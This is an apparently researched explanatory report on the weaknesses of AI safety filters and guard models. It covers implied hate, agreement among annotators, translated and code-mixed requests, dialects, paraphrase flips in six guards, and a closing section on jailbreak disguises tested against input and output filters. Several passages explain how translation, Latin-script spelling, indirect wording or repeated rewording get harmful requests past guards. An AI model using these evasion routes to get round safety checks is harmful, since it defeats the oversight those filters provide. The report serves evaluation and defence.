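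Other recent studies report similar results in less detail. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that OpenAI's GPT-4o often misread hate expressed through metaphor. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested models including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 on coded language in Chinese customer reviews, which is similar to dog whistles but milder. Gemini found the most coded reviews but raised more false alarms, a small Qwen model was the most precise, and DeepSeek had the best balance. All the models had been given a definition and examples, so the task was easier than recognizing unfamiliar coded language without that help.

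The systems also disagree with one another. Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes of the University of Pennsylvania compared seven of them in 2025. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* calls this the first large-scale comparison. *Why do AI models struggle with online hate speech detection?* (2026), an Al Jazeera article that the Dominican Republic Post republished, reports that Mistral's moderation service often scored examples close to the maximum of 1, whichever group they concerned. OpenAI's service gave much lower scores in many categories, sometimes less than half those of other systems. An operator could correct some of this by setting a different threshold for each service, but that would not correct differences in how a service ranks posts or treats particular groups. The study also found inconsistencies between groups.

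The evidence on implied hate is thin. Vergani (2026), in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*, summarises a review of 56 studies published between 2017 and 2025, of which only 17 (30.4%) dealt fully with implied hate. The test sets also do not measure how much hate a filter misses in daily use. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HATEDAY*, argue that biases in such sets have left the real-world performance of detectors unclear, and built a sample to represent a day on Twitter instead.

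### How far people agree on what a post implies

Every score in these tests measures agreement with labels that people assigned, and people often disagree about implied hate. Researchers measure their agreement with a statistic called kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where *P*ₒ is the share of judgements on which annotators agree and *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree 80% of the time and chance alone would produce 50%, kappa is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

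HateCheck's annotators reached a kappa of 0.93, but Röttger and colleagues had tried to write sentences with one clear answer. They left out humour because people judge it so differently, and later dropped 173 sentences to remove doubtful cases. For ToxiGen's subtler statements, kappa was 0.46. For the Implicit Hate Corpus, paid workers agreed less than 30% of the time when sorting tweets into six kinds of implied hate. Three trained research assistants reached a kappa of 0.61 on one batch and 0.55 on a later one. They also rejected about 15% of the tweets that the workers had labelled implicitly hateful.

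Agreement among the workers who labeled the corpus gives a rough idea of how high a classifier can reasonably score. In the first round, which separated explicit, implicit and no hate, all three workers agreed on 45.6% of tweets, and two out of three agreed on another 49.7%. When there was a majority label, the average worker therefore matched it about 83% of the time, even though that worker's own vote had helped to decide it. BERT's best accuracy on the similar task of separating implied hate from harmless tweets was 78.3%, which is much closer to 83% than to 100%. A classifier that scored 95% would match the majority label more often than the workers who voted on it, and might be exploiting some quirk in how the researchers had collected the tweets.

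Some of the disagreement is about values, and more training for annotators won't remove it. *xList-Hate* (2026) cites research showing that people's judgements of hate speech depend on their background and the groups they belong to. Judgements of dog whistles also depend on whether the annotator knows the code. If one annotator recognises it and the other two have never heard of it, the post is labelled harmless by majority vote, and a classifier trained on that label learns to let the code through.

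## How filters handle the same request in another language

The classifiers in the last section mostly read English, but anyone can use a free tool to translate an English message into another language. The office's word list misses "la fiesta es el viernes" whether the sender is hiding something or just speaks Spanish.

In 2023, researchers found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was less likely to refuse harmful requests when they were translated into languages with little training data. Later tests found that the weakness persisted but varied by model. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) compared two models and found that safeguards were generally weaker outside English. In Swahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points. At least one of them also did badly in Japanese and Korean, which have plenty of training data,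 so scarce data can't be the whole explanation.

Those tests concern a model's own refusals. A separate content filter can either translate a foreign-language message into English and classify the translation, or classify the original with a multilingual model.

### Translating into English first

With the first design, a message goes through four steps:

1. The filter identifies the language.
2. A translation system turns the message into English.
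3. An English classifier scores the translation.
4. The filter compares the score with its threshold and applies the verdict to the original message.

If the operator translates requests before filtering them, "La fiesta es el viernes" becomes "The party is on Friday", which even a word list can catch. The operator then needs only one classifier, in the language with the most labelled examples.

The classifier receives only the translation, which can lose the original meaning. In French, "on pend la crémaillère vendredi" announces a housewarming party on Friday, but a word-for-word translation gives "we are hanging the chimney hook on Friday". Slang causes the same problem. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), from Meta's research laboratory FAIR, notes that slurs and taboo expressions often have no direct equivalent in another language. A moderator who reviews the classifier's verdict therefore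 needs the original as well as the translation.

Suppose the translation keeps the harmful sense of 90% of harmful messages, and the English classifier detects 95% of those. If it flags none of the mistranslated ones, the filter catches

$$0.90 \times 0.95 = 0.855$$

or 85.5% of harmful messages. More generally, the detection rate is

$$D = q \cdot d + (1 - q) \cdot e$$

where *q* is the share of harmful messages whose sense survives translation, *d* is the classifier's detection rate on those, and *e* is the share of mistranslated messages that it flags anyway. If it flags half of the mistranslated ones, because a threatening word or two has survived, the total rises to 90.5%. If it flags none, the quality of the translation sets a ceiling. With a translator that keeps the sense only 70% of the time, the same classifier catches 66.5%, and a perfect one would catch only 70%.

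Translation can also create false alarms. A Brazilian who writes "vou matar a saudade da Anna" is looking forward to seeing Anna again, but the literal translation is "I'm going to kill the longing for Anna." Suppose the English classifier wrongly flags 1% of ordinary harmless messages. If translation adds a violent word to 2% of harmless messages and the classifier flags half of those, the false-alarm rate nearly doubles, to 1.98%.

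A language model used as the translator may also refuse to translate abusive text. The FAIR team saw this with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and further training on translation reduced the refusals in every language. People checked a sample of texts that the original model had apparently refused and found that the retrained model had translated them all. However, the retraining sometimes made toxicity detection worse for languages with little data.

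### Classifying the original text

A multilingual model learns from text in many languages and tends to represent sentences with the same meaning in similar ways. A developer trains it on labelled examples in some of those languages and hopes it will recognise the same harms in the others. *CREST* (2025) relies heavily on this carry-over between languages. Its developers sorted 100 languages into groups by similarity, then trained a classifier on one or two well-resourced languages from each group, 13 languages in all.

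This design can preserve an idiom if the model has learned it, but many languages have little training data. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but Chinese and English make up almost half of its 1.19 million training samples, according to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. Thirteen languages account for about 95.4% of the samples. That leaves about 55,000 for the other 106, or about 520 each if spread evenly, compared with roughly 260,000 for English. The Qwen team translated its data into only 15 additional languages, so in many of the remaining ones the guard probably depends on what the underlying language model had already learned. Meta claims support for only eight languages in Llama Guard, according to *PL-Guard* (2025), a study of safety filters for Polish.

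### Which design works better

The FAIR study compared the two designs on ten sets of posts in 17 languages, all written and labelled by people. It measured how well each system ranked toxic posts above harmless ones. The best translating system beat ready-made classifiers trained on other kinds of text in 13 of 16 languages. It beat classifiers trained on the same kind of posts as the test in only three of seven languages, so an operator with good labelled data in a language should usually train a classifier on it.

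The 13 wins slightly overstate translation's advantage, because the researchers chose the best combination of translator and English classifier for each language after seeing the results, and they had more combinations to choose from than direct classifiers. But when they used the same multilingual classifier with and without translation, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages. An earlier study of Reddit, *Multilingual Content Moderation* (2023), also got its best results on most test sets by translating into English, though multilingual models came close.

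With fixed classifiers, translation helped most in languages with plenty of online text, because it was more accurate there, and least where labelled data were scarcest. But when the researchers used Llama 3.1 8B instead, it classified posts more accurately in English translation than in the original language for six of the seven languages with the least data. These results come from small classifiers and a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), so they don't settle whether translation would improve a current guard model.

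### Guard models compared across languages

*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a guard model for 17 languages and a test of 29,000 samples. On the harmful requests in this test, its best model had an F1 of 87.1 out of 100, while Llama Guard 3 scored 68.0. The new guard had an advantage because the test was translated from an English set and the guard had trained on translations of the same collection. By July 2026, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) had reported 86.1 on this test with a model about a ninth of the size.

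A translated test depends on accurate labels. Kumar and colleagues had three people check 50 items in each language, and the majority verdicts on the English and the translation nearly always matched. Agreement was 0.94 on a statistic that, like kappa, equals 1 when agreement is perfect. However, the same people judged both versions, so their first verdict may have influenced their second. Different people judging the same text agreed much less, at 0.46.

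The Qwen team's results on RTP-LX, a multilingual toxicity test, show how much a single average can hide. The table gives F1 scores.

| Guard model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Indonesian | Japanese | 30 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 80.6 | 17.3 | 41.5 | 53.1 | 37.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 47.4 | 46.6 | 50.7 | 49.2 | 46.0 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.2 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 74.6 | 90.2 | 78.6 |
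| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 92.1 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 75.3 | 91.3 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 74.8 | 62.4 | 43.5 | 54.9 | 53.9 | 43.9 |

WildGuard, which was trained on English, would rank first among these filters in an English-only test. PolyGuard, trained largely on translations of WildGuard's examples, does far better than WildGuard in the other languages and only slightly worse in English.

The two Qwen3Guard rows come from the same model and differ only in whether "controversial" messages count as unsafe. Loose mode, which counts them as safe, lowers the score by 17 points in English but 45 in Arabic. The model apparently labeled many of the Arabic prompts "controversial" rather than "unsafe". An operator who chose loose mode after testing it in English would let through far more abuse in Arabic, so each language may need its own threshold.

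Filters look weaker in tests that are not translated from English. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used language models to generate requests directly in 13 language settings, based on regional AI regulations. On the plainest requests, Qwen3Guard 8B detected 44% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 6% of the safe ones. PolyGuard detected 67% and wrongly flagged 22%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard detected 94% and wrongly flagged 27%, but the researchers had given it the relevant rule with each request. OpenAI's standard moderation service detected only 1%.

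Language probably isn't the main reason for these low figures. English is one of the 13 settings, and many of the rules concern how companies develop and use AI, which ordinary moderation doesn't cover. The safe requests also keep the alarming words of the unsafe ones, so the false-alarm rates would be lower on ordinary traffic. Language models labelled the test requests, and individual human judges agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time.

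Zhao and colleagues' languages are all fairly well resourced, and the evidence for less-resourced languages is patchier. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared two guards with human judgements of models' answers to 50 harmful prompts per language. Qwen's guard agreed with the human judges on every answer in Korean, 86% in Bengali and Telugu, and 70% in Swahili. Google's Gemma-based guard also did best in Korean (88%) and worst in Swahili (64%). With only 50 answers, the 70% figure could easily be off by 13 points in either direction. The human judges also read every answer in Korean translation, so some of the guards' apparent errors in the other languages may be translation errors.

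*SEALGuard* (2025) used a much larger set, 80,601 unsafe prompts in English and nine Southeast Asian languages, and found that existing guards were generally less effective in the Southeast Asian languages. One exception was a small version of Llama Guard, which stopped 45% of unsafe prompts both in English and in the Southeast Asian languages. These equal rates are little evidence that it works well, because in Zhao and colleagues' test a version of Llama Guard 3 of the same size flagged 46% of the unsafe requests and 46% of the safe ones, which is no better than chance.

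A filter that works in a given language may still miss harms that depend on local culture. *SEA-Guard* (2026) reports an average F1 of 2.6 on Southeast Asian cultural content for Google's Model Armor, which flagged almost nothing. The paper's largest guard, built for the region, averaged 57.9, ranging from 43.5 for Myanmar to 66.7 for Vietnam. Its false-alarm rate was 8%, compared with 1% for Model Armor.

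A filter that performs poorly in a new language can either miss more harmful requests or raise more false alarms. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) used translated text to test guards that monitor AI agents. Openly available models with 17 to 30 billion parameters tended to block too much, while all the guards that blocked too little had fewer than 10 billion. The open models already raised false alarms on 26–37% of harmless cases in the original wording. The study suggests translating the text first or setting a separate threshold for each language, but it tested neither.

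### Mixed languages and Latin spelling

Bilingual people often mix languages in a single sentence, as in "la party es on Friday". A filter that identifies one language per message may choose the wrong translator for this, or decide that no translation is needed. Kumar and colleagues tested filters on Aegis, an English set of safe and unsafe requests, and on translated and mixed-language versions of it. The F1 scores were:

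| Filter | English | Translated | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 7B | 87.9 | 83.0 | 85.1 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 83.9 | 75.2 | 80.4 |
| MD-Judge | 83.0 | 42.5 | 74.1 |
| OpenAI moderation | 73.3 | 63.8 | 68.1 |
| Google moderation | 74.5 | 73.6 | 72.9 |

Most filters did better on mixed text than on fully translated text, presumably because some English words remained. MD-Judge improved by far the most, scoring almost 32 points higher on mixed text. The English words helped less on CSRT, a set of mixed-language requests designed to test safeguards, where MD-Judge fell from 91.2 in English to 50.0 and PolyGuard fell from 94.1 to 88.6.

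Mixing languages in prompts that test image generators produces a similar effect. *Going PLACES* (2026) collected mixed-language prompts and ran Google's ShieldGemma on both the originals and English translations. The filter rated over 90% of the prompts safe in each form. It flagged 2.13% of all prompts in English but passed them in their original wording. These made up more than a fifth of the prompts it flagged in English.

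Changing the script can weaken a filter more than mixing languages does. Many Bangla speakers type their language in Latin letters, with no fixed spelling. *BanglaShield* (2026) tested six language models as classifiers. The models labelled 47.0% of unsafe prompts as safe in Bangla script and 63.4% in Latin letters. Command A+, one of the six, labelled 87.8% of the unsafe prompts in Latin letters as safe. A model trained specially for Bangla had the lowest overall score in Bangla script, so training a model for a language doesn't guarantee that it can tell harmful prompts from safe ones in that language.

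An operator could convert Bangla written in Latin letters back into Bangla script before classifying it, much as a chat filter turns "p4rty" into "party". But one Latin spelling can stand for several Bangla words, so the filter would have to use the rest of the sentence to choose between them.

### Dialect and false alarms

A filter can misclassify messages in a dialect, even in a language it handles well. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews research from 2019 which found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. The bias came partly from training labels that reflected annotators' misreadings. When researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators became significantly less likely to call it offensive.

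Training data also contains little of the dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major datasets, and that the filters used to clean those datasets disproportionately remove it.

To test whether any unusual spelling or grammar would have the same effect, *Not Safe for All* (2026) compared dialect versions of image prompts with versions containing a similar amount of random typing errors. The typing errors hardly changed the text filters' results, whereas dialect grammar often changed them substantially. Indian English was an exception, since its effect was almost no larger than that of typing errors. A filter's results on one dialect are therefore weak evidence of how it will treat another.

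Filters miss harmful content written in Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore. *Lost in Localization* (2025) tested commercial filters on Singlish, and AWS's filter scored an F1 of 71.2 for hateful content but only 29.8 for insults and 27.2 for self-harm. Someone in distress who writes in Singlish may therefore be less likely to get help from a system that relies on this filter.

### One's own language or a disguise

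A Swahili speaker may write a request in Swahili because it comes naturally, while someone else may use a translator to put a blocked English request into Swahili. If the two messages have the same wording, the filter cannot distinguish the senders from the text.

A filter should block a plainly harmful request whether or not the user chose the language as a disguise. But the filter may start to treat the language itself as suspicious. Suppose 100,000 people use a chatbot in Swahili and ten of them use it as a disguise. A rule that flags all Swahili catches those ten and wrongly flags the other 99,990. A classifier can learn the same rule by accident if its developers translate only harmful examples into Swahili, just as earlier classifiers learned to treat the names of minority groups as signs of hate. To prevent this, developers need harmless examples in every language they include.

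An operator could also look at the account's recent requests, since a switch from English right after a blocked request is some evidence of disguise. But a bilingual user whose harmless question was blocked might retry in their other language too.

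## How six guard models respond to paraphrase

A paraphrase may change only a few words of a message, whereas a translation replaces them all, so paraphrases should be an easy test for guard models, which are supposed to judge meaning. In 2025, Pinneri and Louizos of Qualcomm AI Research reported in *When Meaning Doesn’t Matter* that guard models often give very different scores to answers that differ only in phrasing. That November, they published a further study that measured the problem in six guard models and tried to correct it through training.

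The six guard models are two sizes each of Meta's Llama Guard 3 (1 and 8 billion parameters), IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 (2 and 8 billion) and Google's ShieldGemma (2 and 9 billion). All six served as output filters in the test.

### From one answer to a set of scores

The test has four steps:

1. A language model answers prompts from ToxiGen, the collection of machine-written statements about minority groups.
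2. Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model from Alibaba, rewrites each answer in several ways.
3. The same small model compares each rewrite with the original, and the researchers keep those it judges to have the same meaning.
4. Each guard scores the original answer and its paraphrases.

The score is the probability that the guard assigns to the answer being safe, and anything below 0.5 counts as unsafe. This scale is the reverse of the harmfulness scores in earlier sections, where a higher score meant a more harmful answer.

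In one pair, two refusals with the same meaning received safety scores of 0.98 and 0.41. A filter with the usual threshold would show the user the first and block the second, though neither helps anybody do harm. Pinneri and Louizos also attached a fixed set of refusals to many prompts and scored them with the larger Llama Guard. "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" averaged 0.98, but on at least one prompt it scored 0.96 lower than a longer refusal that averaged 0.999. The guard must have rated the plain apology as almost certainly unsafe there.

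### The label flip rate

To count such cases, the researchers sorted the answers into three bins by the score of the original wording. Answers below 0.25 are confidently unsafe, those from 0.25 up to 0.75 are ambiguous, and the rest are confidently safe. The label flip rate of a bin *B* is then

$$\text{LFR}(B) = \frac{\text{answers in } B \text{ with at least one paraphrase that gets the opposite verdict}}{\text{all answers in } B}$$

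Before any extra training, the rates were as follows, in per cent:

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.80 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.25 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.77 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.06 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.49 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.58 |

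Flips in the ambiguous bin are unsurprising, because a small change in score is enough to cross 0.5. The first column is worrying because, on average, 52% of the answers that a guard had confidently classified as unsafe had a paraphrase that the same guard let through.

The flip rates for confidently unsafe answers rest on very few answers. The study also gives flip rates for all answers first scored below 0.5, meaning unsafe, and the six figures match 31 out of 39, 13 out of 22, 29 out of 43, 47 out of 59, 7 out of 11 and 19 out of 32. It would be a striking coincidence for all six to match such simple fractions if the groups contained hundreds of answers. Each guard therefore probably called only a few dozen answers unsafe, and only some of those were confidently unsafe. The larger Granite Guardian's 60% could be three answers out of five. Its 0.06% for confidently safe answers must come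 from at least 1,500 answers, because a single flip among fewer would give a higher rate.

With numbers like these, the differences between guards in the first column mean little. The gap between the first column and the last is much too large to be chance. The guards may recognise harm only in certain wordings, or some of the original "unsafe" verdicts may have been false alarms. If a guard passes 1,500 answers and flags 40, some of the 40 will be harmless answers whose phrasing happened to lower their scores, and a paraphrase may raise those scores enough for them to pass. The flip rate counts every change from unsafe to safe, whether the guard missed a harmful answer or corrected a false alarm.

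### More paraphrases, more flips

The label flip rate also depends on how many paraphrases each answer has. Suppose every paraphrase has a probability *p* of flipping the verdict, independently of the others. With *n* paraphrases, the chance of at least one flip is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each paraphrase independently has a 5% chance of flipping the guard's verdict, the chance of at least one flip is 5% with one paraphrase, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty, even though the guard is equally stable in all three cases. Real flips are not independent, because a word that misleads the guard may turn up in several paraphrases, so the rate will grow more slowly. But rates from studies that use different numbers of paraphrases still aren't directly comparable.

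The figures above also can't be compared directly with those from studies that count each change separately. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) added retrieved documents to the text that guards read, as chatbots do when they look things up before answering. This changed the verdicts of output guards in 8.4% of cases on average. Ten independent changes, each with an 8.4% chance of flipping a verdict, would produce at least one flip 58% of the time, so the 8.4% and the 52% above may describe guards of similar stability. The rate per change is more relevant to an ordinary user who phrases something once, while the chance of at least one flip is more relevant to someone who keeps rewording a message until it gets through.

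Some systems also change their verdicts even when the input is identical. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded the policy given to language models that grade safety, and GPT-5.4-mini changed 7–9% of its verdicts. It also changed 6.8% of them when given the same policy twice. Subtracting that variation left a rewording effect of 1.1%, which could easily be chance. For a Gemini Flash model, which hardly varied between repeats, the corrected effect was 7.6%. Random variation should matter less for the six guards here, since each score is a probability read directly from the model.

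### Whether a paraphrase keeps its meaning

A flip counts against a guard only if the paraphrase keeps the meaning, so Pinneri and Louizos tested the model that judges this, Qwen 1.5 4B, on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. With ratings of 4 or more counted as equivalent, the judge was right on 82% of pairs. A judge that always answered "no" would have been right on 75%. Of the pairs Qwen accepted, 64% were equivalent, and it accepted 57% of all the equivalent pairs.

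The researchers could require the judge to be more confident before accepting a paraphrase. At a threshold of 0.95, 83% of the accepted pairs were equivalent, but the judge accepted only 14.5% of all equivalent pairs. At 0.98, the figures were 92% and 6.5%. This trade-off is reasonable when a computer can easily produce more paraphrases, because discarded good ones can be replaced, whereas keeping bad ones trains the guard on false equivalences.

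The 64% probably understates how well the judge worked in use. Only a quarter of the test pairs were equivalent, but a program told to paraphrase will mostly produce equivalent text. The judge wrongly accepted about 10% of the pairs that differed in meaning. If 80 of every 100 rewrites keep their meaning, it would accept about 46 good ones and 2 bad ones, so 96% of the rewrites it accepted would be good. However, a bad paraphrase usually differs from its original in a small way that is easy to miss. The same small model also wrote and judged the rewrites, so it could make a mistake in a rewrite and then fail to catch it.

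Some of the study's examples are doubtful paraphrases. The larger Llama Guard scored "Don't let anyone in" at 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" at 0.90, but only the second instruction lets authorised people in. It scored a formal statement that some people must return to their national jurisdictions at 0.50, and "They should go back to their own country" at 0.02. These two have much the same literal meaning, but the second is a familiar taunt against immigrants, so a guard may be correct to rate it as more hostile.

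A stricter check is two-way entailment, which asks whether each sentence follows from the other. If nobody may enter, then unauthorised people may not, but the reverse does not hold, so the pair about access would fail. *LexFlip* (2026) tested this kind of check on 373 sentences from two Quebec statutes, making one small edit to each that changed its legal effect, such as replacing "must" with "may" or "before" with "after". The edited sentences shared nearly all their words with the originals. On average, the two-way check scored identical sentences at 0.784, edited ones at 0.265 and unrelated ones at 0.010. A one-way check scored the edited sentences higher, at 0.432. The two-way check would catch a lost "not" or a changed condition, but it doesn't measure tone, so the taunt might still pass as a paraphrase.

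### Training a guard to be consistent

The training method needs no human labels. For each set of paraphrases, the guard produces scores *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, and the program derives from them a single target score, *t*. It then adjusts a small set of added parameters to reduce the average distance between the scores and the target, which is known as an L1 loss:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - t|$$

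The choice of target score matters. Suppose five wordings of a harmful answer get safety scores of 0.95, 0.93, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.20. Their mean is 0.78 and their median is 0.92. Training towards either pulls the one correct score up towards "safe", so the guard learns to miss all five wordings. This is a common danger because the guards already rate most text as safe, so a low score is often outnumbered. When Pinneri and Louizos tried both targets, the guards' average F1 on BeaverTails, a public set of questions and answers labelled for harm, fell from 71.6 to 71.2 with the mean and 71.1 with the median.

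Their alternative takes account of skew, which is how lopsided the scores are. The study cites the statistician Arthur Bowley, whose measure of skew compares the quartiles, the values that divide a sorted list into four equal parts:

$$\text{skew} = \frac{Q_3 + Q_1 - 2Q_2}{Q_3 - Q_1}$$

In the example, the quartiles are 0.90, 0.92 and 0.93, which gives −0.33. A negative value means the scores have a longer tail towards the unsafe end. The method then sets a cautious target, closer to the low scores than an average would be. With this target, the average F1 rose slightly, to 71.9.

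Training made the larger Llama Guard more cautious. Before training, it gave 0.26 to a statement that people with mental disabilities should be kept away from society, and 0.94 to an archaic-sounding version of it. Afterwards the scores were 0.09 and 0.41, so the guard rejected both. But the score for the instruction to prevent unauthorised access also fell, from 0.90 to 0.44, and the guard started rejecting that too.

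### What the training achieved

The study reports that training cut label flips by about 58%. The table shows the rates before and after training, in per cent, along with accuracy on BeaverTails. The two middle columns split the answers by whether the original wording scored above or below 0.5.

| Guard model | Flips, confidently unsafe | Flips, first called unsafe | Flips, first called safe | BeaverTails accuracy |
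|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0 → 7.3 | 79.5 → 36.8 | 1.29 → 2.90 | 68.4 → 71.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 → 22.2 | 59.1 → 50.0 | 0.54 → 1.59 | 72.5 → 74.6 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7 → 9.0 | 67.4 → 46.8 | 4.28 → 3.63 | 80.1 → 80.5 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0 → 0.0 | 79.7 → 65.4 | 1.48 → 2.33 | 81.2 → 83.3 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1 → 3.0 | 63.6 → 33.8 | 0.84 → 3.56 | 47.8 → 49.0 |
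| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9 → 5.3 | 59.4 → 35.7 | 1.09 → 1.78 | 47.6 → 48.6 |

The 58% is the fall in an average that weights the three bins equally, although one of them holds nearly all the answers. Such an average can fall without any verdict changing. The researchers showed this with temperature scaling, a correction for overconfidence that moves every score towards 0.5 but never across it. At the strength they used for ShieldGemma, a score of 0.20 becomes 0.43, so the answer leaves the confidently unsafe bin but the verdict stays the same. Temperature scaling reduced the smaller ShieldGemma's average flip rate from 35% to 1% in this way.

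The columns divided at 0.5 avoid this problem, and their results are less favorable. The flip rate among answers first called unsafe fell for every guard, from 68% to 45% on average, but the rate among answers first called safe rose for five of the six. Because far more answers were first called safe, the total number of flips may have risen. For the smaller Llama Guard, assuming a test of 1,600 answers, about 31 of the 39 answers first called unsafe and 20 of the 1,561 first called safe had a flip before training, or 51 in all. After training, the figures were about 32 of 87 and 44 of 1,513, or 76 in all. Training made this guard stricter and its unsafe verdicts less likely to flip, but it probably did not make the guard more consistent overall.

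Accuracy improved by 1.7 percentage points on average, which the study reports as a gain of "~2.5%" over the starting level. The gain is modest but useful for a method that uses no labels.

Pinneri and Louizos also tested the guards on styles absent from training, including pirate talk and mock-archaic English. Flips among answers confidently rated unsafe fell for all six guards. Among answers confidently rated safe, flips rose for both Llama Guards (from 13.3% to 17.0% for the smaller and from 6.5% to 10.0% for the larger) and the larger Granite Guardian (from 18.9% to 26.9%). An operator using one of these three guards would therefore block more harmless answers because of odd phrasing.

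A low flip rate doesn't show that a guard is accurate, because a guard that labels everything safe never changes its verdict when text is paraphrased. The smaller ShieldGemma became the most consistent of the six after training, with an average flip rate of 6.5%, but it classified only 49% of BeaverTails correctly, about the same as chance.

### Restyled answers and reworded requests

Other researchers have found similar weaknesses with different tests. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) had already tested four safety judges, including the larger Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, on restyled text. In *Style Over Substance* (2026), adding one sentence that left an answer's content unchanged altered some judges' verdicts 8–20% of the time. One deployed guard was unaffected, so this weakness is not inevitable.

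The training data may be part of the cause. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined the answers to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a widely used training set, and found none that was worded like a refusal but labelled harmful. Another set had 114, or 0.26%. A guard trained on such data gets almost no examples showing that an answer can sound like a refusal and still do harm.

In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi tested five classifiers on paraphrases of 150 harmless requests from two sets that are easy to mistake for harmful ones. At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases. Giving each request its own threshold, based on the scores of its paraphrases, brought this range to 11–23%. But detection on a separate set of attacks fell from 36–100% to 10–42%, so much of the original detection had depended on thresholds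 that also blocked harmless requests.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, comes closest to repeating the paraphrase test on harmful requests. The study took 647 of them from public test sets and prepared an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each. Two language models checked that the versions asked for the same thing, and two people confirmed this on a sample. Each guard's threshold was fixed at the level where it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary chat messages. The guards then flagged these percentages of the harmful requests:

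| Guard model | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 15 | 77 | 94 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 40 | 89 | 99 |
| WildGuard | 54 | 88 | 99 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 59 | 74 | 76 |

These shifts all go the same way, so they are not random. The guards treat bluntness itself as a sign of harm. To test this, Karne measured how Qwen3Guard's internal activity differed between indirect and blunt versions of requests, then added that difference to its activity as it processed indirect requests. The text stayed the same, but the guard flagged 100% of the requests that a chatbot had been willing to answer, up from 26%. Adding a difference measured only on harmless requests raised the share to 96%.

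Indirect requests can still produce harmful answers, so they are not simply milder requests. The chatbot in the study refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer one. For 297 of these, two automatic graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful by the standard of the original request.

Karne also tried to correct this through training, this time with labels. After training on harmful requests in all three wordings, Qwen3Guard detected 98% of the indirect requests that the chatbot would answer, up from 24%. But it also began to flag 16% of harmless messages in indirect wording, because it had learned to treat such wording as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings to the training reduced these false alarms to 1.1%, while detection fell to 89%. The guard still flagged 9% of harmless questions containing an alarming word, compared with 0.4%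 before training. Further training on harmless examples with such words reduced this only to about 5%.

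## Ready-made filters tested on deliberately disguised requests

Karne's indirect requests still read as ordinary English. People trying to make a chatbot break its rules often go further. They encode a request, set it in a story, split it into parts, or work up to it over several messages. Researchers call these attempts jailbreaks, and most tests of them measure only whether the language model complies. In practice, companies usually also put content filters around the model. Two studies from late 2025 tested ready-made filters on such requests. One concluded that filters can stop nearly all of them, while the other found that the best guard model got two-thirds of that study's new prompts wrong.

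### Filtering the request and the answer

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested filters and models together. The team, led from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, merged five public test sets, removed requests that overlapped in meaning, and kept 417 harmful ones. Each has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. The researchers disguised the harmful requests with ten published methods, tried them on seven language models, and checked the results with six filters. They write the arrangement as

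$$\text{Filter}\Big(\text{LLM}\big(\text{Filter}(P)\big)\Big)$$

where *P* is the user's prompt and LLM is the language model. A disguise works only if the request gets past the inner filter, the model gives a harmful answer, and the answer gets past the outer filter.

For request *i*, let *a*ᵢ be 1 if the filter flags the request and 0 if it doesn't, and let *b*ᵢ be the same for the answer. With *N* harmful requests, the study's three measures are

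$$D_{\text{in}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i \qquad D_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i b_i \qquad \text{Pass} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (1-a_i)(1-b_i)$$

The three measures are the detection rate at the input, the detection rate at the output, and the share of requests that pass both checks. The output rate covers answers to all the requests, including those the input filter would have blocked, so the same request can count toward both detection rates. If a filter flags 60% of requests and 50% of answers, the share that passes both checks could be anywhere from 0% to 40%.

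### What the answer reveals

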